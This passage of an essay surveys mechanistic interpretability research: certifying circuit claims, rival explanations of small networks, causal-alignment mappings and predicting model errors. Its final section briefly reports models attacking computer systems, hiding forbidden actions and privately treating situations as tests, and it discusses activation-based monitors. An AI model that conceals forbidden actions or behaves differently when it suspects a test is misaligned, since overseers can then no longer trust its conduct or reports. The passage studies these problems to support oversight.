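He and colleagues applied this to language models with a test called indirect-object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so its right answer is "John". They replace the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with those from the donor run, and the swap succeeds if the model then prefers "John". They look for the smallest set of heads whose swap succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

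Pythia-160m is a small language model with 144 attention heads. Its developers trained it ten times, changing only the random seed. All ten versions chose the right name on 91% to 99% of prompts, but the smallest set contained one head in two versions, two heads in four, three heads in three, and five heads in one. The five-head set is the smallest that a search found, so a smaller set may exist, but the other sizes are exact. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one version and on only 23.6% in another.

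The mechanism also changed during training, and almost none of this change was visible in the model's answers. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads that carried it grew from one to five.

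Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. A head that succeeds on 90.1% of prompts counts as a complete set, and one that succeeds on 89.9% does not, so a tiny change in the network can turn "one head" into "two heads". How hard it is to certify such a count depends on how far the success rate is from the threshold, regardless of how much the reported counts differ.

To test whether they could predict how many interventions an audit would need, He and colleagues used seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and three tasks. They searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and registered each claim with its expected number of interventions before the audit began. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the audits needed a number within the predicted range.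 The success rate is high partly because they registered only claims that the pilot had supported and ran only audits that fitted their budget. The results therefore show that a pilot is a good guide to what an audit will find and how many interventions it will need, but not that most published claims about circuits would survive an audit.

One working example shows that a set of heads is large enough, but showing that it is the smallest possible requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The audits again found different mechanisms in models with equal accuracy. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads to do so, while the smaller and larger ones needed exactly three.

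Researchers usually skip the certificate and just check whether any candidate set scores above the threshold on a batch of prompts. This goes wrong more often than one might expect. A set with a true rate of 89.5% can easily score 91% on 100 prompts, and testing more sets makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. For the Pythia runs, the table shows how often different methods accepted false claims that one fewer head would be enough.

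| Method | All false claims | Claims false by at most two points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 100 prompts | 12% | 38% |
| Estimate from 2,000 prompts | 3.1% | 15% |
| Certificate | 0.1% | – |

The estimates from the search itself supported 151 of the 855 false claims, or about 18%, which was worse than the result from a fresh batch of 100 prompts. A researcher who had just discovered a circuit would be likely to report the search estimates.

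### Thousands of explanations for one small network

He and colleagues certify statements about particular components. Finding the algorithm that a network runs is more ambitious, and the evidence that it can be done is much less encouraging. Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could list and test every possible explanation. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

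Méloux and colleagues first deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR, and 85 circuits did. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. They accepted an interpretation only if it was consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it, yet they found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

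They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for where in the network it might be running. They tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR within the network's depth. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 159 different ways.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may compute the same quantity twice. A working circuit may also keep working when a harmless neuron is added, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts that hardly matter. A test with four combinations of inputs is also easy to pass, even with some noise added. But none of these objections accounts for the same network being perfectly aligned with two different algorithms.

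The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

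### When the mapping does the computing

Sutter and colleagues show that the choice of mapping between algorithm and network can make causal alignment meaningless. The simplest mappings match each variable to certain neurons. Researchers more often use linear mappings, which can match a variable to a direction that runs across many neurons. Nothing in the definition of causal alignment requires this, and some networks do appear to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues therefore allowed any reversible mapping and proved that every algorithm for a task is then perfectly aligned with every network that meets five conditions:

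1. The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
2. Every input leaves different activations in each layer.
3. In each layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network's layers leave room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions show why most clearly. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from them and look up what the algorithm would have stored. After a swap, it can select activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The swap then reveals nothing about how the network computes its output, because the mapping itself is carrying out the algorithm.

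Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice. They trained flexible mappings on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on that task. On the task with two pairs of items, an untrained network reached over 80%. The choice of mapping also affected conclusions about trained networks. With linear mappings, information about whether the first pair matched seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible mappings.

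The flexible mappings never made the network look as if it stored the first item, apparently because they were still not powerful enough. More importantly, a mapping for indirect objects that did well on familiar names failed on prompts with new names. Testing a mapping on inputs unlike those used to fit it can therefore expose some of the spurious ones, just as the wrongly ordered brackets exposed networks that only counted.

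Linear mappings avoid the theorem, but the researcher then has to assume that the network stores its variables linearly. As in the fish market, the data may not be able to confirm that assumption. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

### What can be settled and what stays open

A certified claim about attention heads can be correct even if a long list of rival explanations is also correct. For example, swapping the outputs of two particular heads might change the answer on more than 90% of prompts of a certain kind. That would still be true if swapping another pair worked equally well, or if two researchers described the heads' role differently. In Koopmans and Reiersol's terms, the swap's success rate is an identified feature.

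Such a claim does little to identify the algorithm. Heads at the last word may only pass on a name that earlier layers picked out, and those layers could have done so in several ways. A different number of heads also need not mean a different algorithm, since networks can implement the clock algorithm with either 154 or 254 neurons.

A certificate also protects only against chance results. Somebody could fit a very flexible mapping to a network with random weights, then certify that swaps made through the mapping succeed more than 90% of the time. The certificate would be valid even though the network could not do the task. He and colleagues avoid this problem by naming the heads before each audit and swapping their outputs directly, without a fitted mapping.

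Whether two models share a mechanism depends on whether one compares what their components do or where those components are in the network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token (a word or part of a word) in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with several random seeds. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, around step 1,000, but their position in the network varied much more.

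### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that none of this matters. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a system, and several explanations may do that equally well. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On the opposing view, an explanation should describe what happens inside the network, and two incompatible explanations cannot both do so.

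The comparison with physics is less reassuring than it looks, because the two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, whereas rival circuits can give different predictions for experiments nobody has yet run. If one circuit includes a neuron that another leaves out, a researcher who takes the second to be the whole mechanism will expect no harm from deleting that neuron, while one who believes in the first will expect damage. They can test this by deleting it. Later experiments may therefore distinguish explanations that pass the same tests today. The pragmatic view gives a reason to try, because a wrong explanation will eventually make bad predictions.

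Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model's ordinary choices depend on a proxy goal, because they need to know which pathway the model normally uses.

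Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to single out one explanation. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, many explanations were about equally simple, and one extra neuron would be an odd reason to dismiss a quite different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

### Predicting errors from the inside

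Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the pragmatic view in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter language model would answer correctly after a distribution shift. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% when the researchers changed the currency format.

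Huang and colleagues' best method uses interchange interventions. It starts with an algorithm whose variables researchers have already located in the model with a linear mapping. One variable might be the position of the name that the model should give. To judge the model's answer to a new prompt, they copy the variable's stored value from the run on that prompt into runs on several familiar prompts that the model got right. If the outputs change as the algorithm requires, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and they predict that its answer is correct.

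They compared this swap test with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other uses a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, on the scale used for the bracket networks, where guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, it shows the best of several versions.

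| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The swap test did best in eight of the ten shifts tested. On price questions in the familiar format, the probe scored 0.96 and the swap test 0.91, so anyone choosing between them on familiar data would have picked the probe. But the probe had apparently learned signs of a correct answer that stopped working when the currency changed. Attention patterns had also helped predict how the bracket networks would treat unfamiliar strings.

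Variables that were better aligned generally predicted errors better. However, some variables in early layers had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction to choose between two locations that are equally well aligned. This would help identify the useful explanations, but it would not make an explanation unique.

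The method needs a known algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. Its advantage over confidence was small on the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from law to algebra and had little in common except their format. Competition mathematics is harder still. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. In the first trials, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method relies on a known algorithm, and the figures are only a rough baseline because their margins of error are 7 to 10 points.

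### From complete explanations to monitoring

Some of the largest research teams no longer treat a complete explanation as their main goal. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

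Lindsey reports that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but he mostly stresses urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Investigators can work on these problems without identifying the exact algorithm a model is running. They may only need to know whether the model represented an action as forbidden before taking it, which is a claim about a single feature.

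*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such questions that translates activations into ordinary text. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so.

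Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true. If the first copy always wrote "test" for real use and "real use" for a test, the second could learn to undo the swap and reconstruct just as accurately. Starting both copies from an ordinary language model makes such a code unlikely, because the words begin with their usual meanings, but the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.
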